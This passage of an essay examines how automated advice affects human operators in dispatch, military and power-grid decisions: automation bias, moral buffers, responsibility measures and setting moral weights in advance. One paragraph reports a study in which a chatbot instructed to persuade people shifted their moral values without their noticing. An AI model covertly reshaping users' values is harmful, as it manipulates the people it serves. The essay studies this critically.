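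The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, since about 82 per cent of the alerts in the trial were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. The dispatchers' judgement therefore prevented many unnecessary responses but also left some arrests unrecognised. The software missed about 15 per cent of cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, so it could not have replaced the dispatchers.

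The second trial is closer to a moral trade-off because it concerned who should get a scarce ambulance. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations at two Swedish dispatch centres in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In about half of 1,845 such situations, chosen at random, a program marked the patient it rated at higher risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient got the ambulance. The researchers analysed 1,245 of the situations and counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst, or if the patients' scores were tied.

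| Who chose the patient | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Chance | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the program's advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| The program, had staff always followed it (estimate) | 72.2% |

The improvement from 62.5 to 68.3 per cent is uncertain. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues found that changing the random numbers used to fill the gaps could change whether the result was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. But its results are in the same direction as those of the pooled experiments. The advice helped the dispatchers, but they departed from it in about 19 per cent of cases, which seems to have reduced the gain.

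Having staff check only the low-confidence cases would not have solved this. The program showed staff whether its confidence was high or low, and it was right in an estimated 78.5 per cent of high-confidence cases and 67.4 per cent of low-confidence ones. Staff followed it about equally often in both. Even if they had followed every high-confidence recommendation and used their own judgement for the rest, they would have been right in an estimated 71.8 per cent of cases, no better than the program. Low confidence marks the cases a machine is more likely to get wrong, but people may find those cases just as hard.

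However, the dispatchers had already used their judgement before they asked for advice. The researchers told them to leave out cases in which the choice depended on where the patients were, on a danger such as lying outdoors in the cold, or on whether health workers were already with one of them. Many of Meehl's broken-leg cases would fall into these groups. The trial therefore gives no reason to remove the dispatcher. It suggests that a dispatcher should first decide whether a case suits the program and, if it does, be reluctant to override its advice.

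The advice also shortened the median wait between the start of the comparison and the dispatch of an ambulance to the chosen patient, which was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. The delay term in the formula depends on what people would otherwise be doing, and here they would have spent longer discussing the patients.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

People often accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that 80 students took part, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better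 overall.

The computer's users made two kinds of error. They missed events when it failed to alert them, and they followed its advice when it was wrong. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that 39 of the 40 users made the second kind of error, although they could have checked other information that contradicted the advice. But *Automation*, a report on this research, found that people with the computer did modestly better than people without it on events where it made no error. In a later experiment, people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds.

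Later research found automation bias in experts too, not only in students using a simple simulator, and training does little to remove it. This is partly because leaving a reliable machine unchecked is usually sensible. An operator with several tasks has to neglect something, and a machine that almost never fails is an obvious choice. Other operators do look at the reading that contradicts the machine, but explain it away or fail to take it in.

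The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to supervise the machine and to do whatever the designers could not automate. Bainbridge gave several reasons why this goes badly:

- **Attention.** Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare fault for more than about half an hour.
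- **Speed.** If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check its reasoning in time. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.
- **Skill.** Operators who rarely control the system by hand get worse at it. They then have to take over when something unusual has happened and the task is at its hardest.

A grid operator who has watched a program choose districts for five years may therefore be less able to choose them than when the company installed the program. The company cannot count on the operator's old skill as a backup unless it provides practice, either in a simulator or by letting people make some of the decisions the program could make.

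Bainbridge's argument also means that the terms in the formula depend on one another. Suppose better software reduces the error rate from 10 to 1 per cent, and operators, who now rarely see mistakes, catch only a fifth of them instead of half. The check then avoids 0.2 units of harm per decision, down from 5.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) looked for this pattern in 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They later acknowledged that their data didn't include professional operators working in realistic settings.

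Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested how different amounts of automation affected professional crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews used a system that helped them run test procedures. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation on the study's own measure.

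Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the system that helped the crews kept working. The objection is strong, since a working aid should help people deal with a broken valve. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less involved. The size of the lumberjack effect in real control rooms therefore remains unknown.

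Operators can also trust a machine too little. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 92 people, mostly engineering students, who were observed in a simulated chemical plant. Many of those who had AI advice preferred the familiar written procedures on their screens. Some turned to the AI only when time was short, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. People who tried to follow both the AI and the procedures sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then gave up on the AI. If a company tries to correct excessive trust by warning operators about the software, they may override it needlessly more often.

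### Ten seconds to veto a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Cummings, operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training in a highly complex system. They were on the loop, meaning the system would fire unless they stopped it.

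An operator who has only ten seconds to press a button can hardly find out whether the computer is wrong. Petrov, in the Soviet bunker, had minutes, and the radar gave him a second source of evidence. If operators have no time to consult other evidence, they will catch almost no errors, and the check will prevent almost no harm, however well they would judge with more time.

A longer veto period might have saved the airmen, but it would also have given a real missile more time to reach the troops the Patriots were protecting. If each launch had required approval, the battery would have held its fire when an operator was unsure, which is safer for friendly aircraft but more dangerous for the people on the ground. Whoever chose the default therefore made a moral trade-off between the two groups' safety before any operator saw an aircraft.

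### How much better than people must the machine be?

A team from philosophy, law and computer science proposed a rule for such systems in 2019. With limited exceptions, organisations should not use automated tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People watch an obviously poor tool closely, so they are unlikely to rely on it too much.
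2. People stop watching a tool that is usually right, although it still makes mistakes that matter.
3. People also stop watching a tool that is almost never wrong, but this does little harm.
4. Tools in the middle are therefore the most dangerous, and nobody has found a way to keep people alert to their mistakes.

If no machine is good enough to make a whole decision, the team recommends splitting the decision into parts. The machine should take only the parts it does much better than people, and people should do the rest without interfering in the machine's part. For example, a grid program could calculate how much load each line carries while a person chooses which district to spare. The team accepts that a weaker tool may sometimes be useful if it draws on information that people lack, but then the person has to keep working on the same question as the tool.

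The proposal gives good reason not to install mediocre software just because a human can veto its decisions, but it may be too strict as a general rule. The Swedish program was far from perfect, yet dispatchers who used it seem to have chosen better than those who did not. In the pooled experiments, people also usually did better with imperfect AI than without it. If the realistic alternative is a tired dispatcher with no help, waiting for an almost perfect machine could lead to more deaths.

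The strict rule is more convincing where a rare mistake would be catastrophic. Average performance over ordinary shifts can look excellent even if the tool leaves operators unable to cope when it fails. A company would need to test such failures separately, by having the software give wrong advice in a simulator, before concluding that operators and the software were safe together.

### When nobody has the answer key

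To count errors, researchers need to know the right answer, such as whether a Copenhagen patient's heart had stopped or whether a hotel review was fake. The factual parts of a choice between two districts, such as the number of ventilator users in each, also have right answers. The formula therefore applies to them, and so does the evidence that people catch fewer of a reliable machine's mistakes.

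If an operator overrides the program because they disagree with it about how much each person's risk should count, nobody can score the override as a correction or a mistake. If a council has adopted an order of priority, the company can measure how often operators depart from it, but that doesn't show whether the council's values are right.

Scoring decisions in the Swedish trial required a choice of this kind. The patient with the worst vital signs was treated as the one who should go first. A dispatcher who instead gave priority to the patient who would benefit most from an early ambulance, or to the one who had waited longest, could have been marked wrong for a defensible decision. The program's developers also gave weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 to the four predictions in its risk score, such as whether the patient would need an urgent journey to hospital. They chose the weights to make the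 score behave like a standard medical one, but the weights still affected which patients waited.

The Copenhagen figures leave a similar question open. By the trial's estimate, obeying every alert would mean 28 more full responses for each additional arrest recognised. How many extra responses are worth making depends on how much the service should care about other patients who might wait longer.

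The causes of automation bias probably carry over to moral choices, apart from any effect on how responsible operators feel. An operator with no time to check the number of ventilator users also has no time to think about what they are owed. In the 2024 analysis, people improved the result where they were better than the AI, but it is less clear whether this carries over to moral choices. It might if operators are better judges of values than the AI, but someone would first have to show that they are, and there is no agreed measure for doing so.

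Keeping an operator at the desk only so that someone can answer for the decision means accepting any net harm from the check. In the opening example, with a 1 per cent error rate, residents and patients would bear a harm of 1.68 units per decision, equivalent to about 17 extra wrong decisions per 1,000.

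## Does automated advice weaken the operator's moral judgement and responsibility?

Keeping an operator so that someone can answer for a decision makes sense only if the operator treats the decision as their own and has real influence over it. Automated advice may weaken both the sense of ownership and the influence. It may also change what the operator thinks is right, which would undermine the case for involving people because of their moral judgement.

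### The moral buffer

Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that an interface or an automated recommendation can put between people and the harm they cause. Screens create part of this distance by keeping the victims out of sight. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70 per cent of volunteers refused when the other person was close by, but only 35 per cent refused when that person was elsewhere and out of sight.

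People can also treat a recommendation as if it were the decision. Cummings's example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. She worries that because its predictions have been accurate, overworked staff may come to follow it by default and feel that the computer turned off the life support.

Grid operators were already far from the residents before anyone installed a program to choose which districts lose power. With the program, operators can also think of the choice as the program's rather than their own.

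Cummings distinguishes a moral buffer from moral disengagement, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura. People who disengage morally silence their own conscience so that they can do something they would otherwise condemn. A moral buffer is a feature of the tool or procedure, and it can affect an operator who only wants to do the right thing. For example, a screen that shows megawatts but no residents acts as a buffer if it leads an operator to approve a power cut without thinking about ventilator users. An operator who accepts the program's choice because it spares their parents' district, and tells themselves that the computer decided, is disengaging. As the second case suggests, a buffer can make disengagement easier.

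Cummings proposed the idea of a moral buffer but did not test it. Later experiments have tested parts of it, often by asking people how responsible they feel.

### How responsible people feel

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at a military academy in Brussels acted as drone operators. In each scenario they decided whether to attack a group of enemies. In the morally difficult scenarios, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding fire could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in some rounds and 4 in others, and worked both with and without AI recommendations. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

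The average rating of felt responsibility was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. Time pressure lowered it from 73 to 71. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and participants who had advice still felt largely responsible. The only reported effect on decisions came from the type of scenario, so the study gives no evidence that the advice changed what people chose.

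*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a very similar experiment, does report such a change. Some of the AI's recommendations were obviously wrong, and participants who had its help were more likely to make those wrong choices. Time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when it made a mistake. In a control room, this adjustment would help only when operators notice the mistake.

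Ratings depend on what people are willing to admit, so some researchers use an indirect measure. When people cause something deliberately, the interval between their action and its effect seems shorter to them than after an involuntary movement. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) describes it as a possible way to study the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, reports that many studies have found that automation weakens this feeling. However, the sense of agency is not the same as moral responsibility. A manager who orders a power cut by telephone may feel no physical control over it and still feel fully responsible.

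People may also turn to a machine to feel less responsible. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants shared money with another person and could choose to involve an AI in the transfer. Those who involved it gave less. People who normally care more about others, and who would presumably feel worse about an openly selfish choice, involved it most often. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, those who already planned to keep the money may have been keener to do so. Still, the pattern looks more like moral disengagement than innocent distancing from the decision. Operators seldom gain anything from cutting off a district, so they have less to excuse, but they may still want relief from guilt.

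### When the machine narrows the options

A machine can restrict people's options instead of just advising them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared on the screen. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. It left the right action available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

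Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. The single-option group decided faster and more accurately than everyone else, but people with two or four options were no more accurate than people with six.

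The single-option group's accuracy is weak evidence of their judgement, because the only action they could choose was the right one. More surprisingly, having two options was no better than having six. The AI removed the worst actions first, so it may have eliminated only those that participants would have rejected anyway, leaving the same difficult comparison.

Participants could always reject every action, but they rarely did:

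| Actions available | Times participants rejected them all, out of 700 decisions |
|---|---|
| One | 22 |
| Two | 11 |
| Four | 6 |
| Six | 11 |

These figures add up to 50, although the paper later gives the total as 44. By either count, participants rejected everything in less than 2 per cent of decisions.

Faas and colleagues think this was rare because doing nothing could not have saved the drone. They call such an option a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to add one so that the person appears to have a choice. For example, a screen with one button to cut off North and another to let the whole grid collapse gives a grid operator no say in which district loses power. Adding an option to cut off a second district would not help if that district contained the region's main hospital, because nobody would ever choose it.

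The experiment ended with a drone crash that no action could have prevented, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one. They had no way of knowing that their options were useless, and some had crashed the drone earlier through their own mistakes. But the result suggests that a designer could give operators useless options to make them feel responsible for harm they could not have prevented. People with only one option may have felt less responsible because they actually were less responsible.

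The single-option group did not make up for this by holding the AI's developer more responsible. They assigned less responsibility overall, which might be how a responsibility gap looks to the operator.

The participants were online volunteers, most of whom presumably had little or no experience flying drones, and nothing real was at stake. The first nine emergencies also had right answers. The study therefore provides some evidence about how restrictions affect people's sense of responsibility, but not about whether restrictions make people worse at choosing between two groups who are both in danger.

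### Advice on whether to fire

Advice can change a decision to kill, at least in a simulation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

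| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy before the robot answered | 72% | 65% |
| Identifications they reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions about firing they reversed when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final accuracy when it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

It made little difference whether the robot had a human face and gestures or showed its answer in a text box.

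Participants were not necessarily careless. Suppose someone is right 72 per cent of the time, the robot is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the robot are

0.28 × r to 0.72 × (1 − r)

The robot is the better choice whenever *r* is above 0.72. People in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so switching made sense. Their mistake was to rate it so highly without having seen its results. A company can correct that kind of mistake by showing operators the program's record.

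The experiment is better evidence about automation bias than about moral judgement, because the participants were mainly trying to remember a symbol. Once they had changed their minds about who was in the picture, it was natural to change their minds about firing. They kept some moral caution, since those who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their decision than those who had first identified enemies.

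### Advice on what is right

Dilemmas in which participants know all the facts are a better test of moral judgement. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people 18 variations on the trolley problem. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI, but was actually a researcher playing recordings in a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what people normally thought right.

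The researchers gave each person a deviation score, where a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave bare answers. The first two averages did not differ significantly, but the AI without reasons clearly had less influence.

In the video call, the answers people wrote on a private form differed from their spoken ones 56 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent in both AI groups. Many of them had apparently agreed aloud only to fit in. People who agreed with the AI nearly always wrote the same answer in private, so they probably meant it, at least at the time.

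With only about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the human group and the group whose AI gave reasons. The paper also describes its score confusingly. It says the reference answers came from the people who answered alone, which would make a low score a sign of independence. The interviews fit the researchers' reading better. One person who had heard bare answers called the AI a "soulless machine", while people who had heard reasons tended to describe it as rational and well informed.

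*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which giving reasons for the advice made no difference. In May 2023, the researchers asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor".

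| Source of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. That would help to explain how a moral buffer works, because even a recommendation without reasons lets people stop struggling with the choice. The two experiments may differ in their results because Krügel's participants read a single piece of advice, while Venerina's heard an AI contradict common opinion a dozen times. An adviser whose answers keep sounding wrong may need to give reasons to stay credible.

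Long experience with an adviser does not seem to protect people. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians meant 6 million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers meant 4 million.

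When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet about the same share changed their answer after a robot's advice as after a human's. No comparison group repeated the question without advice, so some of the changes may have come from answering it three times.

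Nearly all these answers were hypothetical. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people made a real donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The advisers' effects could have cancelled out if they pushed in different directions. The result is still a reason not to assume that people always act on opinions an adviser has shifted.

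Some shifts in opinion do last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, and the change was larger two weeks later. They did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Nobody instructs a load-shedding program to persuade operators, but those who see it recommend the same priorities every week might gradually adopt them.

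People are more wary of letting a machine act than of asking it for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose among three AI advisers for a series of everyday tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12 per cent of choices when the task was to consult an adviser, and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf. An operator who would never let a program make a moral decision may therefore still be willing to take its advice, and the other experiments suggest that the advice can determine much of the decision.

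In studies that compared human and machine advisers directly, the two usually had about the same influence, so replacing the program with a colleague would not solve the problem. But a colleague advises one shift, while a program can give every operator the same advice on every shift. If the program's priorities are wrong, the moral judgement of the whole control room may drift in the same direction.

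### How much of the outcome the operator decides

Feeling responsible is different from making a difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure causal responsibility, meaning how much of the outcome depends on what the person did, as distinct from blame or legal liability. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains once you know everything about the machine's part in it:

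Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system carries out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The slash before the Ys means "given". H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which for a single variable is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). The formula's result is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if they reveal nothing about it.

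Suppose a program recommends cutting off North half the time and South half the time, and the operator follows 95 per cent of recommendations of each kind. Before you see the recommendation, either district is equally likely to lose power, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Afterwards you can predict the outcome with 95 per cent confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

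The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. It shrinks quickly as agreement rises:

| Recommendations the operator follows | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when they perform major functions in the system, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading. Their example is a weapon whose operator always makes the final decision. Their formula gives the same score whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, as long as the operator's decisions are the same.

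The measure can give a careful operator and a careless one the same score, though. An operator who studies every case and agrees with the program 99 per cent of the time, because it is nearly always right, would score 0.08. So would a colleague who reads nothing, rejects 1 per cent of cases at random and approves the rest. An operator who ignores the program and tosses a coin would score the maximum of 1.

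The careful operator may be fully morally responsible, just as a minister is responsible for signing a civil servant's well-argued proposal. The operator understood the decision and could have refused. Douer and Meyer do not deny this. Their score measures the person's unique contribution to the outcome, averaged over many decisions, not what the person deserves. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time and its characteristics are known. If the program improves, a careful operator will agree with it more often and their score will fall, although they are as conscientious as before.

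A low score is still a useful warning that a company's operator may be careless. The company could check by giving the operator wrong advice in a simulator, because a careful operator would reject most of it and a careless one would approve nearly all of it.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, in which the operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Douer and Meyer note that this can happen when designers keep people in the loop for unexpected events they may be unable to handle.

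One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control room panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Cummings names the way the control room presented information as one of the primary causes of the accident, yet the operators received much of the blame.

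A moral buffer and a moral crumple zone can affect the same person. A grid operator who approves a program's choice of district for a power cut may feel during the shift that the program made the decision. If a resident dies, investigators may still blame the operator, whose name is on the approval.

Elish's cases show that operators sometimes take blame for failures that other people helped to cause, though an operator may deserve part of the blame. The cases do not show how often this happens. The experiments on advice do not settle the matter either, because they mostly measure how responsible people feel, not how others judge them after an accident.

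### Losing practice at moral decisions

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 of "moral deskilling". She argues that people learn to judge well by making moral decisions repeatedly, much as they learn a craft. If machines take over those decisions, people may lose their moral skill or never develop it. She also thinks well-designed technology could strengthen moral skill.

The claim that automated advice erodes operators' moral skill is still a conjecture. Its best support is an analogy with the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described. None of the experiments on advice measured moral skill over time. The cadets worked with their advisers for three months, but nobody compared their moral judgement before and after. The chatbot's influence on people's opinions lasted at least two weeks, but this does not show that their moral judgement got worse.

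It is also unclear how much moral skill operators have to lose, since years of work without clear feedback may not have taught them to weigh one group's safety against another's.

Deskilling is more plausible for the ability to notice who is at risk, because operators do find out when they have overlooked someone and can learn from it. An operator who has only approved a program's choices may never learn to ask whether a school gym has become a shelter. Researchers could test this by giving the same simulated emergencies to operators with and without years of automated advice. They would leave some vulnerable people out of the program's data and count how many operators in each group noticed.

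## Can the moral choice be made in advance?

Automated advice can bias operators towards the program's answer and leave them little practice at deciding for themselves. Both problems matter less if people make the moral choice before the emergency, when they have time to think and can consult those who will bear the consequences. The system then carries out their choice, which they can record as a ranked list, a set of numerical weights or a signed directive for a particular machine.

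### Ranked lists and weights

Operators in many control rooms already work from ranked lists. Power companies in Texas keep lists of critical customers they try not to cut off. Some operating manuals for dams rank the safety of the dam above that of towns, and towns above bridges.

In its strictest form, a ranked list works like this:

1. Compare the options by the harm they do to whatever ranks highest.
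2. Discard every option that does more of this harm than another option would.
3. If several options remain, compare them by the next item on the list, and so on.

Suppose a grid must shed 100 megawatts. The operator can cut off feeder A, a line that supplies one part of the city, or feeders B and C together.

| | Cut off A | Cut off B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Medically dependent residents who lose power | 12 | 3 |
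| Households that lose power | 20,000 | 29,000 |

A list that puts medical need first cuts off B and C, and never gets as far as comparing the households. It would give the same answer if B and C supplied 290,000 households. A weighted rule puts a limit on this. Let *m* be the number of households without power that is as bad as one medically dependent resident without power. The total harm is then

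cutting off A: 12*m* + 20,000

cutting off B and C: 3*m* + 29,000

Cutting off B and C does less harm if 9*m* is more than 9,000, so the weighted rule agrees with the list only if one such resident counts for more than 1,000 households. Designers who choose either rule take a position on whether one does, perhaps without noticing.

The weight combines the risk of death with a value judgement. If the power cut gives each dependent resident a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, a weight of 1,000 equates one expected death with a million households without power. If the chance is 1 in 100, the same weight equates it with only 100,000. Doctors and equipment suppliers can estimate the risk, which depends on how long the power cut and the batteries last, but the public should decide how many households should lose power to prevent a death.

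The designers should ask the dependent residents and their carers, who know what a power cut does to them. They should also ask other households on all three feeders, because some will have electric heating or small children. A council or regulator should then adopt the weight and be accountable for it. A simple vote of everyone affected would be a poor substitute, because 49,000 households could easily outvote the 15 dependent residents.

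Even a good weight leads to bad decisions if the register is out of date. If 4 of the 12 residents on feeder A have moved away, the break-even weight rises from 1,000 to 1,800. A program with a weight of 1,500 should then cut off A, but it will keep cutting off B and C until somebody corrects the register.

### Asking the people affected

In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a method for getting such weights from the people a decision affects. They worked with a US nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to hundreds of organisations. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) describes how they built a preference model for each of 18 people, including donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. Each model scored the possible recipients on eight features, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The models then voted on where a donation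 should go. According to *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021), one benefit is that people are more willing to accept a policy they helped to make.

A grid company could do something similar by asking people to choose between pairs of power cuts. Someone who would cut off B and C in the example, but not if they supplied 65,000 households, has a weight between 1,000 and 5,000. The company would also have to decide how to combine the answers, which is a moral choice too, because voting and averaging can lead to different decisions. Suppose five people have weights of 200, 600, 1,500, 3,000 and 10,000. If the break-even weight is 2,000, they would vote three to two to protect the larger number of households, but their average weight of 3,060 would favour the dependent residents.

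Later work has extended the idea. *Local Justice* describes a 2020 method in which people first say which characteristics should affect a patient's priority for a kidney, and the weights are then estimated. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a community sets some of the weights in a formula for dividing a budget before the formula runs. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* tested in simulations whether a computer could recover the weights behind a set of judgements. The estimates improved with more judgements and less noise. *Local Justice* raises the risk that accurate estimates of what people think can still reproduce their prejudices. If most people surveyed cared less about disabled residents, the program would give those residents less weight.

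Consultation also helps only if it reaches the right people. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consulted "external stakeholders" about a program that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the stakeholders the agency named were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, along with a family court judge. The official documents do not record the designers considering or rejecting the concerns of affected families. Asking people repeatedly without changing anything also leads to what *The Right to AI* (2025) calls participation fatigue.

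### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes advance rules for autonomous weapons and other military machines that act too fast, or too slowly, for people to supervise them attentively. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. An "advance control directive" would work roughly as follows:

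1. A commander and a team of legal, technical and operational experts rehearse the mission in simulation. They slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones so that people can follow them.
2. They decide what the machine may do, what should trigger each action and what it must not do. They also consider harmful inaction, such as sailing past a vessel in distress.
3. The commander signs a document that sets out the machine's limits, the permitted missions, the commander's values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.
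4. The machine acts within the directive, checks conditions against those the planners expected and keeps a record.
5. People review the record and use it to improve the next directive.

Automatic load shedding suits making the choice in advance, because relays typically disconnect customers within half a second of the frequency reaching the set level. A grid company could replay past disturbances slowly, show planners which districts each setting would cut off, and have a named person sign the final list.

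The medical comparison also gives reasons for caution. Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and the possibilities are very hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for, because designers can restrict them to a few functions.

A patient signs a directive for their own body, while a commander or a grid manager signs one for other people. In reply to a related objection, Devitt argues that commanders also put themselves at risk, because they take on moral and legal responsibility and may suffer psychologically if things go wrong. That risk gives them a reason to take care, but not the consent of the people affected. A directive for a power grid would have a better claim to residents' consent if they had helped to set the weights.

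### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations and gas wells across Texas. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, began ordering local companies to cut off customers. The grid's frequency soon fell to a level at which many generators could disconnect after nine minutes, and it stayed there for more than four minutes. The ordered cuts peaked at 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, according to the official inquiry by FERC and NERC, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

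The local companies had lists of critical customers to protect, including hospitals, police and fire stations, water plants and people with life-sustaining equipment at home. But most of the gas production and processing facilities the investigators surveyed had no such protection. When companies cut power to these facilities, less gas reached the power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse.

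The moral priorities on the lists were reasonable, but the lists left out gas facilities that hospitals indirectly relied on for power. This mistake was easy to make. A facility was listed only if it notified its power company, and one application form excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT did not foresee the problem because it ordered only the total amount of power to cut and left local companies to choose which lines to shut off. But in 2011, an inquiry into an earlier winter emergency had recommended that companies review which gas facilities were critical.

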